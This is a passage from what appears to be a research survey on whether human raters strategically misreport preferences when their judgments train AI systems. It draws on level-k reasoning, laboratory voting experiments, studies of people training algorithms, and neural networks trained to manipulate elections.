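Kleine Buening and colleagues and Wojtowicz and colleagues both assume that raters optimise fully, finding the best misreport however hard it is to work out. Neither paper models raters who reason only a few steps ahead, but several of the papers' guarantees still apply to them.

Voting by issues and random dictatorships with fixed weights are exactly strategyproof, so no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever they believe about the others. This protects both mechanisms from raters at levels 1 and 2, provided that, as with the simple median, raters stay sincere when they have nothing to gain. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments also make sincerity optimal at both levels, if raters understand the payments.

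The pessimistic median offers weaker protection. It limits how much a rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters report, so the limit applies at both levels. But a level-1 rater may still misreport for a small gain, and many small misreports together could shift the median where opinion is closely divided. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their bound on lost value only to raters who use a weakly dominant report, one that is at least as good for them as any other, whatever the other raters do. A level-1 report need only be the best reply to sincere raters, so the bound does not cover it.

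When raters know one another's preferences, assuming that they reason shallowly also does not avoid the value lost to strategyproofness. A method that never rewards a level-1 misreport, whatever the raters truly want, is strategyproof, because any reports the others submit could be sincere. In the worst case it therefore still achieves only 1/N of the possible value. A developer has more freedom if raters have only rough beliefs about each other's preferences.

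Limited reasoning and limited knowledge may well prevent elaborate manipulations, such as the one that exploits bullet points, but they are much less likely to prevent simple exaggeration. When labels are noisy and the developer pools them, a rater gains by exaggerating no matter what the others report. Level-1 and level-2 raters therefore behave the same way, and neither has to predict anything about the other raters.

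## Laboratory elections: how people with limited foresight vote

Theory can predict how a voter at each level of reasoning would vote, but not how many people reason at each level. Real elections are of limited help because researchers seldom know voters' true preferences. In the laboratory, experimenters avoid this problem by paying participants according to which option wins. Someone who gets €4.20 if A wins, €2.70 if B wins and €0.90 if C wins presumably ranks them in that order. The experimenters then work out how someone with those preferences would vote at each level of reasoning, and assign each participant to the level that fits their actual votes.

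Most estimates of reasoning depth come from games other than elections. When Rosemarie Nagel ran the two-thirds guessing game in 1995, first guesses clustered near the level-1 and level-2 choices, and hardly anyone chose 0. In 2004, Camerer, Ho and Chong fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to data from many games and found that an average of about 1.5 steps fitted the data well. Under the Poisson distribution they assumed, that average puts about 22% of people at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and the remaining fifth at higher levels.

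Later estimates vary with the task. *Strategic Thinking in Jury Decisions* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2023) cites a study of auctions in which only 15% of participants thought about the other bidders' decisions at all. In the paper's own voting experiment, participants' levels of reasoning were distributed much as in other games.

### Why a sincere vote reveals so little

A person may vote sincerely without thinking about anyone else, or may think several steps ahead and conclude that sincerity is best. The ballot is the same in both cases, so collecting more ballots does not help with the identification problem of telling them apart.

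*Examining Monotonicity and Saliency Using Level-k Reasoning in a Voting Game* (2014) describes an election simple enough to show how this works. Groups of five voted for green or red, and the experimenters assigned each person a colour. Participants earned more if their own colour won, but also if they had voted for the winner:

| Payoff to someone assigned green | Green wins | Red wins |
|---|---|---|
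| Votes green | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Votes red | 0 | 1 |

Suppose everyone knows that three people are green and two are red. At level 0, all five vote for their own colour and green wins. At level 1, the two red participants expect this and switch to green. Nobody has a reason to change their vote at level 2, so the paper calls voting for the majority's colour the stable strategy. The three green participants vote green at every level, so their level of reasoning can't be inferred from their votes. The two red participants' votes can only distinguish level 0 from higher levels.

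In the experiment, 75 students each voted in 8 to 24 rounds. Some received a flat fee, some ordinary performance pay, and some double that. In some rounds they knew the colours of all four other participants, and in others they knew only two.

| Share of votes that followed the stable strategy | Flat fee | Ordinary pay | Double pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew all colours | 77.5% | 96.9% | 98.8% |
| Knew two of the other four | 61.3% | 76.3% | 86.9% |

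(The paper also prints the figure for ordinary pay and full knowledge as 99.9%, so one of the two is a misprint.)

Even if everyone in a fully informed group voted sincerely, 60% or 80% of the votes would match the stable strategy, depending on whether the colours split 3–2 or 4–1. The 77.5% in the top row for participants on a flat fee is therefore compatible with very little strategic thought. The figures for participants on performance pay require more, because most of the minority must have switched from their sincere votes.

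Participants with partial knowledge followed the stable strategy least often when the two colours they saw both differed from their own (57.7% of the time, compared with 87.1% when both matched). The paper attributes this to an extra step of reasoning. It calculates that a green participant who sees two reds, and expects everyone else to vote sincerely, would expect to earn 0.75 from voting for either colour. But the calculation wrongly assigns 0 to voting red when the two unseen participants are both green. In that case the other four votes split evenly, so voting red makes red win and earns the participant 1. With this corrected, voting red is worth 1 and voting green 0.75, so one step of reasoning is enough to favour red. The low figure may instead reflect the difficulty of working with probabilities.

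Doubling participants' pay made a clear difference only when they had partial knowledge. They may have thought further ahead for more money, or they may have reasoned to the same depth and made fewer careless errors. In the paper's second model, quantal response equilibrium, people make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost them more. Both explanations predict more stable votes as pay rises.

Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, so none of this is manipulation. The red participants switched only to earn the bonus for backing the winner. The experiment measures foresight in a voting setting rather than willingness to distort a result.

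### Reading depth from messages

Çelebi and Penczynski recorded jurors' reasoning as well as their votes in an experiment where juries of three or six guessed whether an urn was red or blue. Each juror privately saw one ball, which had a two-thirds chance of matching the urn's colour. The jury's answer was red only if every member voted red, just as some juries convict only if they are unanimous.

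Level-0 jurors ignore the ball they see. A level-1 juror votes for the colour of her ball. A level-2 juror expects the others to do the same, so she votes red even after seeing a blue ball. Her vote matters only if all the others vote red, which means that they all saw red balls. In a jury of three with independent draws, a red urn is twice as likely as a blue one after two red balls and one blue ball. A level-3 juror expects the others to vote red whatever they see. She can learn nothing from their votes, so she votes for the colour of her own ball, as a level-1 juror does.

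Levels 1 and 3 therefore cast identical votes, and someone who votes red without thinking casts the same vote as a level-2 juror. To distinguish them, Çelebi and Penczynski had participants justify their decisions in writing to a teammate, and used these explanations to assign each participant to a level. People at each level voted much as the model predicts, whatever the size of the jury.

However, level-1 reasoning was more common in juries of six than in juries of three, which Çelebi and Penczynski attribute to the harder task. In equilibrium with independent draws, jurors who draw a blue ball should vote red about 66% of the time in the larger group, compared with 32% in the smaller one, but the participants did not vote red more often in the larger group. Depth of reasoning therefore varies with the task, and researchers cannot measure it in a guessing game and assume it will be the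 same in a consultation. A more complicated procedure may make people reason less deeply.

The messages are better evidence than votes alone, although having to explain a decision may make people think harder about it. The jurors also all wanted a correct answer, whereas people who disagree about how an AI system should behave have a reason to mislead each other.

### Borda: many insincere ballots, few successful ones

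Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, used a level-k model to compare plurality, the Borda count and approval voting, in which people approve as many options as they like. Participants chose the best response most often under plurality, and they also voted sincerely most often. Both can be true because a sincere vote is often the best response. Participants voted least sincerely under Borda but did not find the best response. The results for approval voting were in between.

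An earlier Borda experiment seems to conflict with these findings. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, report that manipulation was surprisingly rare. They divided 144 people, almost all undergraduates, into committees of three that ranked four options. In each committee, one informed voter knew the other two members' true rankings, while those two knew only their own.

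The informed voter ranked the options A, B, C, D. The other two ranked them B, A, C, D and C, B, A, D. First place earned 4 points and last place 1, and ties went to the option earliest in the alphabet. If the other two are sincere, the informed voter's ballot has these effects:

| Informed voter's ballot | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (sincere) | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 | B |
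| A, D, C, B (buries B) | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 | A |
| B, A, C, D (puts B first) | 8 | 11 | 8 | 3 | B |

Burying B takes one step of reasoning and would have raised the informed voter's pay from €2.70 to €4.20. Yet when informed voters knew the others' rankings but not their votes, only 11% cast a ballot that would have elected A against sincere opponents, and 17% did so under a different set of payoffs for the other two members. When informed voters also saw the other two ballots before voting, they took 50–52% of their opportunities to manipulate.

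Voters who did not manipulate often did not vote sincerely either. In the 72 cases in which informed voters had not seen the other ballots, about 24% voted sincerely, 14% manipulated and 47% put B first, although they preferred A. Neither level 0 nor level 1 predicts putting B first. Many of the voters who did so said they were trying to avoid a low payoff. If the other two vote sincerely, putting B first extends B's lead from one point to three, which protects against an unexpected vote that might elect C. Kube and Puppe call this satisficing, or settling for an acceptable result instead of trying for the best one.

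This caution may have been reasonable. Compared with getting B for certain, manipulation would gain a voter 5 units of the experiment's currency if it elected A and lose 6 if it elected C, so it would raise expected earnings only if it succeeded more than about 55% of the time. Over all rounds, the uninformed voters were sincere in 63% of cases, so both members of a pair would be sincere only about 40% of the time. Some of their insincere ballots would still have let A win, which improves the odds, but a voter who doubted that the others would vote sensibly had good reason to be careful, and it would be wrong to count that voter as a shallow reasoner.

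Bassi's findings and those of Kube and Puppe are therefore more compatible than they first appear. Both experiments found that people often cast insincere Borda ballots but seldom the ones that would have served them best. The results look different depending on whether one counts insincere ballots or successful manipulations. Both counts matter to a developer who trains a reward model, because an insincere comparison distorts the data even if the rater gains nothing from it.

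Differences in design may explain the rest. Showing voters the other ballots made manipulation at least three times as common. Yet about half of these informed voters still missed their chance to manipulate, and shallow foresight can't explain that, because they had nothing left to predict. They may have failed to work out the right ballot, or they may have preferred not to cast it.

Repetition probably mattered too. Kube and Puppe's participants played three rounds, one in each role, and saw no results until the end, so they could not learn from what had worked. In Granic (2016), *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, groups of seven held eight elections in a row with the same preferences and saw each result. Four of the seven agreed that option B was the worst but disagreed about which option was best. Everyone ranked D second, and D would have beaten each of the others in a head-to-head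 majority vote. If everyone voted sincerely under plurality, B would win with three votes.

With enough practice, groups usually defeated B under plurality, Borda and approval voting, even when past results were their only information about one another's preferences. These uninformed groups also often elected D under Borda and approval voting, but almost never under plurality, because D was nobody's first choice and its support didn't show up in past results. Past results can therefore substitute for reasoning about other voters, but only to the extent that ballots reveal what those voters want.

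The size of the reward is a third possible explanation. A gain of €1.50 may be too small to justify much effort, and the green-and-red experiment suggests that higher pay helps most when the task is hard, but nobody seems to have repeated Kube and Puppe's election with larger stakes. Fairness appears to matter little. When Kube and Puppe changed the payoffs so that all three members would earn the same amount from B instead of A, informed voters manipulated about as often as before.

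### When the rule is too complicated to game

*Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people vote strategically only when the calculation is easy. Its 23 sessions in Lille, Montreal and Paris had 734 participants, in groups of about 21 or 63. Five candidates stood at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Each participant also had a position on the line and earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance to the winner. A person at 11 would earn 19 if the centrist at 10 won but only 10 if the candidate at 1 won. Groups held four elections in a row under each rule and saw the scores after each one.

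Under plurality, strategic voters only have to pick their favourite among the candidates who have a chance of winning, and the calculation under approval voting is also fairly easy. A model of fully strategic voters predicted individual votes very well under both rules. It did poorly in elections with a runoff between the top two, where a voter whose favourite is sure to reach the runoff may do best to support a weak opponent for the other place. Participants in those elections used a simpler rule of thumb instead. Under the single transferable vote, where the calculation is hardest, they voted sincerely.

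Participants could have voted as the model predicts under plurality by reasoning only one step ahead, even though the model assumes that voters correctly predict how everyone else will vote. They saw the previous scores, and their votes gathered on two candidates as the series went on. This can happen when each person simply responds to the last result.

The four rules also produced very different winners. The centrist, who was the broadest compromise and would beat any rival in a majority vote, won 79% of the elections under approval voting, 54% with a runoff, 49% under plurality and none under the single transferable vote. People found the single transferable vote hardest to game and voted sincerely under it. But only three to five people in a group of 21 are closest to the centrist, so sincere ballots can easily eliminate this candidate early.

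A more recent experiment casts doubt on the idea that complexity keeps people voting honestly. Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, compared Borda with instant runoff, which is the single transferable vote with one winner. Participants saw the ballots of several computerised voters before casting their own, so any mistake came from working out the effect of a ballot rather than from mispredicting other voters. They also had to answer every question correctly in a test on the rules before voting.

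As expected, participants found the best ballot less often under instant runoff than under Borda, and less often with four candidates than with three. Under Borda, but not under instant runoff, they did better with practice and when they spent longer on a decision. They would have earned more in the instant-runoff elections if they had submitted the ballots they cast under Borda.

But only a few of the instant-runoff ballots were sincere. Participants more often used other rules of thumb, such as swapping their first and second choices or copying the computerised voters' rankings. Swapping, which Dellis and Kröger call lifting, was more common under instant runoff than under Borda. Copying was equally common under both voting rules.

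Lifting resembles what Kube and Puppe's cautious voters did when they put B first. Kube and Puppe attribute that ballot to uncertainty about the other votes, but Dellis and Kröger's participants had no such uncertainty. At least some people seem to swap their top choices because they find the problem confusing and the swap looks strategic.

It is unclear why participants voted sincerely under this rule in one experiment but not in the other. Blais and colleagues' participants faced a simple political spectrum and voted without first seeing one another's ballots. Dellis and Kröger's participants saw a complete set of ballots, which may have prompted them to react. A rule's computational difficulty makes successful manipulation rarer but does not guarantee honest reports. For an organiser who wants to know what people think, failed attempts at strategy may be no more useful than successful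 ones.

### Averages and medians with real people

An average is much easier to manipulate. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had 120 people, mostly students, divide 100 units of money among three public projects in groups of five. Each person had an ideal division and earned less the further the result was from it. Half the groups used the mean of the five proposals. The others used the median for each project, scaled so that the three amounts added to 100.

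Each group worked with three different sets of ideals. For each set, it voted in five rounds where people knew only their own ideal and three where they knew everyone's. The experiment produced 2,880 individual proposals and 576 group results.

| | Mean | Scaled median |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that exactly matched the person's ideal | 6.2% | 19.0% |
| Results identical to the one from sincere proposals | 0% | 13.5% |
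| Efficient results when everyone knew all the ideals | 64.8% | 88.9% |
| Average payoff per round, out of a possible 200 | 33.3 | 39.3 |

A result is efficient if no other division would make one person better off without making somebody else worse off.

Participants quickly saw how to manipulate the mean. When they knew only their own ideals, the share of sincere proposals fell from 21% in the first round to 2% by the fifth, excluding one role for which sincerity was an equilibrium strategy. About 36% of all proposals under the mean rule matched the equilibrium exactly, which usually meant giving all the money to one project.

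Participants did not need to reason their way to the equilibrium. From the second round on, 47% of proposals were the best reply to the others' previous proposals, which a participant could work out from the last result and their own last proposal. With one set of ideals, the equilibrium required two people to put all their money on a project that was not their favourite. In that case, only 11% of proposals followed the equilibrium, but 28% were best replies to the previous round. This suggests participants reasoned one step from what they had observed, as level-1 reasoners do from their anchor.

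If everyone had reached the equilibrium, manipulation would have changed the results very little. In one set of ideals, sincere proposals average 23, 22.6 and 54.4 for the three projects, while the equilibrium gives 20, 20 and 60. In the other three sets, the sincere and equilibrium results are even closer. But fewer than 3% of the results under the mean were equilibrium results, and more than a third were inefficient even when participants knew everyone's ideals. The problem was probably that the misreports failed to balance, as in the earlier level-k example, rather than misreporting itself.

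The difference in average payoffs may partly reflect the payment scheme. Puppe and Rollmann paid participants 200 units for a result that matched their ideal but only 64 for one 10 units away, which favours a rule that often selects somebody's exact ideal, as the median does. The median still did better when measured by total distance from the five ideals, but the difference was barely significant.

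The scaled median is not strategyproof, and the experiment included two sets of ideals that one person could exploit. In the set just described, if everyone voted sincerely, the project medians would be 10, 10 and 60, which become 12.5, 12.5 and 75 when scaled up to a total of 100. The person who wanted 20, 20 and 60 could propose 35, 35 and 30, which would lower the third median to 30, and scaling would then give exactly 20, 20 and 60. None of the participants found this manipulation, although it takes only one step of strategic reasoning, so the number of steps in a manipulation is a poor guide to how hard it is to discover.

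Even so, most proposals under the median were insincere. About 60% were best replies to sincere proposals by the others, but many people had several best replies and did not choose the sincere one. When everyone's ideals were known, participants whose proposals could decide the result were sincere 42% of the time, and the rest 19%. Some participants later said they had tried to irritate the others when nobody knew anyone else's ideals.

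This undermines an assumption behind several theoretical guarantees, that people with nothing to gain will vote sincerely. Kube and Puppe found something similar among their uninformed voters, a quarter of whom voted insincerely, even excluding votes that participants described as random. To test whether these voters were defending themselves against a better-informed opponent, the researchers reran the election with 96 new participants and told them that nobody had extra information. The share of sincere votes among people in the same roles hardly changed, at 73%. Kube and Puppe suspect that people who have made the effort to attend an experiment feel they ought to do more than state their preferences.

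### From paid elections to panels on AI behaviour

None of these experiments asked people how an AI system should behave, so applying them to that question is an extrapolation. The result about averages probably transfers best, since many of Puppe and Rollmann's participants exaggerated before they had seen any results. Many members of a public panel that averages ratings would probably do the same, unless they had other reasons to be honest.

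They may well have such reasons. A student who gets €4.20 if A wins has no opinion about A, and so loses nothing by misreporting a preference. A citizen on a panel may want to put a sincere view on record, or may care about the outcome far more than a student cares about a few euros. The first motive favours sincere voting and the second favours strategic voting, and experiments with paid preferences cannot show which is stronger.

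Participants in the laboratory also knew the voting rule, and sometimes had to pass a test on it. Raters who compare an assistant's answers often do not know how the developer will combine their choices, and few would guess that fitting a reward model resembles a Borda election. Deliberate burying should therefore be rarer among them than in Kube and Puppe's committees. But a rater could still mark down every answer of a kind she dislikes without knowing the rule.

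These elections also had only two to five options, whereas a panel might rank dozens of principles. Dellis and Kröger's results suggest that successful manipulation would become rarer as the list grows, but they don't suggest that people would vote more honestly.

The results are harder to extrapolate to larger groups. Most of the groups had between three and seven members, so each person had a real chance of changing the result, whereas almost nobody does in a panel of a thousand. In Puppe and Rollmann's median groups, the people without influence were the least sincere, although theorists usually expect people without influence to be sincere. If that behaviour carries over, a large panel could collect many insincere reports from people who gain nothing by them.

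Organisers have most control over what participants can see. Kube and Puppe's results are a reason to hide running totals and other people's ballots until voting closes. The learning seen under the mean rule is a reason for caution when the same people take part repeatedly and see each result. In a closer test of AI training, researchers would pay participants according to the trained model's final behaviour, have them compare many pairs of its answers, and vary how much they know about how the developer combines their choices.

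## Experiments on people who know that their choices shape an algorithm

A ballot in a laboratory election only helps to choose the winner, but a choice that a developer uses as training data often both settles something now, such as whether a song keeps playing, and changes what a system does later. To find out whether the later effect alters people's choices, researchers tell some participants that a system will learn from them and compare them with participants who don't expect this.

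### Rejecting money to teach an AI fairness

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. Both get the proposed amounts if the responder accepts, and nothing if the responder rejects. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but real responders often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which participants responded to offers from other people and from an AI. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI proposer. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account by the researchers' university, WashU. Across the experiments, participants who believed they were training the AI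 changed their choices to make it propose fairer splits, whether or not they could benefit themselves.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, describes two such experiments. Each participant responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. In the first experiment, with 213 people in the analysis, the training group expected that in a later session they would face the AI they had trained. They rejected offers of $1 to $3 more often than the control group and accepted higher offers about as often.

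Participants who were training an AI may have rejected low offers to get better offers later. The second experiment, which recruited 339 people, therefore added a group whose AI would only face other participants. This group rejected low offers about as often as the people who were training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group. The reported test statistics imply that the training groups accepted low offers less often than the control group by about a third of a standard deviation in the first experiment and about two-thirds in the second.

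Participants gave up very little money by rejecting an offer. The researchers drew one round at random and paid participants 5% of what they had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was drawn and nothing otherwise. Treiman and colleagues accept that people might behave differently with more at stake. The training groups, but not the control group, also saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder that an AI was learning from them, so some of the difference between the groups may come from feeling watched.

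### Whether the participants were thinking ahead

In the 2024 experiments, Treiman and colleagues invited participants back for another session and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI before kept up their changed behaviour. Anyone who had rejected low offers only to influence the AI should have gone back to taking the money. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. One of them, Wouter Kool, told WashU that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences", though the team had not asked them about their motives.

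In the original design, foresight and a gut reaction to unfairness both favour rejecting a low offer, so a rejection could come from either. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated them in three further experiments by having participants train an AI responder instead of a proposer. Some participants expected to make offers to this AI in a later session. Suppose one of them gets an offer of $2 out of $10. If she accepts, she gets $2 now, and the AI may learn to accept $2 from her later, leaving her with $8. If she rejects, she gets nothing now and may teach the AI to reject her low offers later.

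A participant who wanted as much money as possible and looked one step ahead would therefore accept. Participants who were training the AI rejected unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues infer that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation. But someone who wants AI systems to insist on fairness might also reject the $2 after careful thought. Either way, the result counts against the idea that these participants were calculating how to profit from the training. A change in behaviour is therefore not necessarily evidence of a level-1 best response.

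### Telling listeners what the algorithm measures

Treiman and her co-authors did not tell participants how the AI would learn from their choices. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues focused on this information in their experiment, reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024). They built a music player, recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657.

The researchers first told a random half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study would learn what music people in general like. Everyone then listened for five minutes as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers randomly told each participant that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, that it would now give more weight to how long they spent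 on each song, or nothing new. The player actually picked songs at random throughout, so the recommendations could not have caused any differences between the groups.

| Average change in the second session | Songs liked or disliked | Songs skipped within 5 seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting recommendations, compared with not expecting them | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |
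| Told that likes count more, compared with no new message | +2.9 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Told that listening time counts more, compared with no new message | −3.0 | No clear change | No clear change |

People who were told that likes counted more rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who were told that listening time counted more. A developer who compared the two groups without knowing what each had been told might conclude that the first group had much stronger opinions about music.

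Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. Cen and colleagues reply that the message about listening time reduced likes without mentioning them, and that people who expected recommendations clicked more on parts of the player that no message had mentioned. This makes a pure demand effect unlikely. However, people may also pay more attention to a music player when they expect to get something from it, and that alone could produce more clicks.

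One result fits poorly with the idea that listeners were carefully choosing their signals. If they were, the message about likes should have made the most difference to people who expected recommendations, because only they had anything to gain. Cen and her co-authors found no clear sign of this difference, which they call surprising. They suggest that people already assume from experience that likes matter most, and so use them more whenever recommendations are at stake. A listener who does this follows a general rule of thumb about algorithms and largely ignores what she has just learned about this one.

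Some evidence suggests that people adapt more when they have more to gain. Among participants who used music services more than once a week, those who expected recommendations rated 4.7 more songs than those who did not, while the difference among less frequent users was 1.5. Age mattered less than the researchers had predicted. Participants under and over 35 both adapted, although younger participants mainly skipped more songs and older ones mainly rated and clicked more.

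After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% described clearly adapting their behaviour on their own platforms, 28% did not, and 25% gave unclear answers. These figures are rough because ChatGPT sorted the free-text answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, apparently between sessions. The question also gave examples of the behaviour, which may have prompted some people to say yes.

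The answers are more informative than the percentages. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Another avoided pressing "like" on songs they enjoyed, so that similar ones would not fill their feed. Others kept several accounts, or used private browsing to stop a passing interest from affecting their recommendations.

### Responding strategically but badly

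People who know what an algorithm measures may still respond to it badly. *Strategic classification* is the study of people who change their observable features to get a favourable decision from an algorithm, such as admission to a university. In most models in this field, people find the easiest change that works. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) instead models people who can misjudge how much each feature counts.

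For example, suppose a university admits applicants whose weighted score reaches 60, with 70% of the weight on maths and 30% on an essay. An applicant with 40 in maths and 80 for her essay scores 52. If she believes the weights are 60% and 40%, she thinks her score is 56. She works just hard enough to raise her maths mark by 5 and her essay mark by 3, which she expects to bring her to 60.2. Her actual score is 56.4, so the university rejects her.

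In the user study, people made this kind of mistake even though they had information about the weights. They tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The errors grew when the algorithm used more features or weighted them less evenly. When the weights were similar, some participants put too much effort into whichever feature started lowest, perhaps because it looked most in need of improvement.

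Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that an organisation does not always benefit when people misjudge its algorithm, even though such people are worse at gaming it. Qualified applicants may underestimate what they need to do and fall short, while unqualified ones overestimate it and get in. In that case the organisation would do better if everyone gamed the system competently.

Raters face a harder version of this problem because they usually have no list of features or weights. If the user study's results carry over to them, a rater who wants to change a reward model would often target the wrong feature, and her misreport would distort the data without getting her the assistant she wants. Many insincere Borda ballots in the laboratory similarly failed to help the voters who cast them. However, nobody in the user study was training a model, so this prediction about raters is an extrapolation.

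### Teaching and misreporting

Participants can deliberately influence a system without misreporting to it. A report is insincere only if it answers the organiser's question falsely. In the ultimatum game, the responder chooses between taking $2 while teaching an AI to make low offers and taking nothing while teaching it to make better ones. Nobody asks her what she would accept in ordinary life, so rejecting the offer is sincere if she prefers the second combination. The developer is mistaken if he reads her rejection as a record of how she behaves when no AI is learning.

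The choice a participant makes when she knows it will shape an algorithm may be better evidence of how an AI system *should* behave than her ordinary behaviour, because it reflects the standard she wants the system to follow. It would be worse evidence for a developer trying to predict how customers will respond to low offers.

If a thumbs-up means "I like this song", the Blink-182 listener misreported. But the false answer was meant to help the algorithm find music the listener would enjoy, and it took nothing away from anyone else. A rater who rates a good answer low because it competes with her favourite, by contrast, is trying to outweigh other raters who like it.

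One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether a person would send the same report if she were the only one training the system. The responder who wants fair offers and the listener who wants more punk both would. The rater would have no reason to bury the rival, because nobody else's reports could make it win. She might still misreport if she thought the system learned badly from honest answers, but a developer could fix that by explaining or improving the system. A strategyproof aggregation rule addresses only the conflict between raters.

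### When other people train the same system

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about such conflicts, because participants did not need to consider what other people would teach the system. The listeners expected recommendations based on their own behaviour. Looking ahead in this setting means anticipating what an algorithm will do later, whereas a level-2 participant anticipates how other participants will try to influence it. The experiments therefore test level-1 behaviour at most. A possible exception is that people who trained an AI for others may have hoped that others would do the same for them. Treiman and colleagues suggest testing this by removing the later session.

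Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, studied a situation closer to that of a rater in a large pool. They used dictator games, in which one player chooses between two ways of dividing money and the other has no say. Each dictator made 30 choices, and an algorithm then used choices like these to predict a 31st. The prediction determined half of the players' total payment.

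| Whose choices trained the algorithm | Whose payments it decided | Dictators' choices |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator's alone | The dictator's own pair | Less selfish |
| The dictator's alone | Another pair | Less selfish |
| The dictator's and one other dictator's | Both dictators' pairs | More selfish |
| The dictator's and 99 other dictators' | The dictator's own pair | More selfish |

A dictator in the largest pool supplied only 1% of the data, so taking more now barely affected their later payment. This financial incentive does not seem to explain the greater selfishness, because dictators who trained an algorithm for another pair had no influence on their own later payment and stayed less selfish. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that sharing the training with others weakened people's sense of responsibility. In the journal version, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) add that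 the resulting algorithms favoured selfish decisions.

The experiment cannot show which group behaved more like people normally do, because everyone in it knew they were training an algorithm. The dictators in large pools may have used the crowd as an excuse, or they may have stopped making a special effort to set a good example. Either way, people's choices depended on how many others were contributing, which matters for a developer who tests a procedure on individuals and then pools the answers of thousands.

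The researchers also asked dictators what they believed about other dictators. Where a dictator's choices still had a large effect on other people's payments, those who expected others to be selfish were more selfish themselves. A strategic participant who wanted a particular result, and expected the other trainer to pull the algorithm towards selfishness, would instead be more generous to compensate. The pattern looks more like conformity, or like selfish people assuming that others resemble them. The researchers measured these beliefs and did not assign them at random, so the experiment cannot show that the beliefs changed anyone's choices.

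### An experiment to separate level 1 from level 2

A better test would vary what participants know about the other people training the system. Suppose three people each enter a number from 0 to 10 for how cautious an assistant should be, and the developer sets its caution to the average. The experimenters give each person a target and pay them more the closer the average is to that target. One participant has a target of 5 and knows that the other two have targets of 6.

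To bring the average to 5, she needs the three numbers to total 15. If the others enter their true targets, she should enter 3. But each of them, expecting sincere reports of 5 and 6 from the rest of the group, would enter 7 to bring the average to 6. If she anticipates this, she should enter 1. The experimenters could put her in three situations:

| What she learns about the other two | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
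|---|---|---|---|
| They entered their targets without knowing that the numbers would set the assistant's caution | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| They know how the developer will use the numbers, and the experimenters pay them in the same way | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| They have entered 7 and 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Only a level-2 participant changes her number between the first two situations. In the cognitive hierarchy, a participant who thinks each of the others is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1 would enter 2 in the second situation, which is still lower than the 3 she would enter in the first. Someone who exaggerates out of habit would enter about the same low number both times.

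The third situation checks whether she can do the arithmetic. If she enters 1 when she sees the other numbers but 3 when she has to predict them, she has trouble predicting other people's strategies. If she fails even when she can see the numbers, a high number in the second situation is weak evidence of how deeply she reasons. Participants should see no results between rounds, so that they cannot learn the right answer by trial and error. They could also explain their choices to a teammate in writing, as Çelebi and Penczynski's jurors did.

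The average suits this test better than a reward model fitted to pooled, noisy comparisons, because raters at levels 1 and 2 behave alike under such a model. Researchers could first use the average to measure people's depth of reasoning, then replace the assigned targets with participants' own opinions about the assistant, collected beforehand for a purpose that gave them no reason to misreport. This would show whether people who can reason about other raters choose to do so when they care about the answer.

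## Simulated voters: neural networks and language models as manipulators

When people fail to manipulate an election, it is often unclear whether they lacked information, miscalculated or did not want to. Software removes some of this uncertainty because researchers can decide exactly what a program knows about the other voters, change its size, and run it through thousands of elections. The results may also soon apply to real participants, since anyone taking part in a consultation could ask an AI assistant how to vote.

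### Networks that learn to manipulate

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained over 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically. Each network acted as one voter in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six options, while everyone else voted sincerely. The researchers tested networks of 26 sizes on eight voting rules, with six kinds of information about the electorate. The table shows each kind of information for the 23 ballots from the first section.

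| Kind of information | What the network would receive |
|---|---|
| Plurality scores | A 8, B 9, C 6 |
| Plurality ranking | B, then A, then C |
| Majority results | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Margins | A beats B by 1, B beats C by 3, C beats A by 7 |
| Order of the margins | C's win over A is the largest and A's win over B the smallest |
| Sincere winner | Depends on the rule; C under Borda |

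None of these is enough to reconstruct the ballots, so a network cannot calculate the best ranking to submit. It also receives a number for how much its voter values each option. It then assigns a probability to every possible ranking (720 with six options) and submits the most probable one. During training, the researchers adjusted each network to favour the rankings that would have given its voter the best result.

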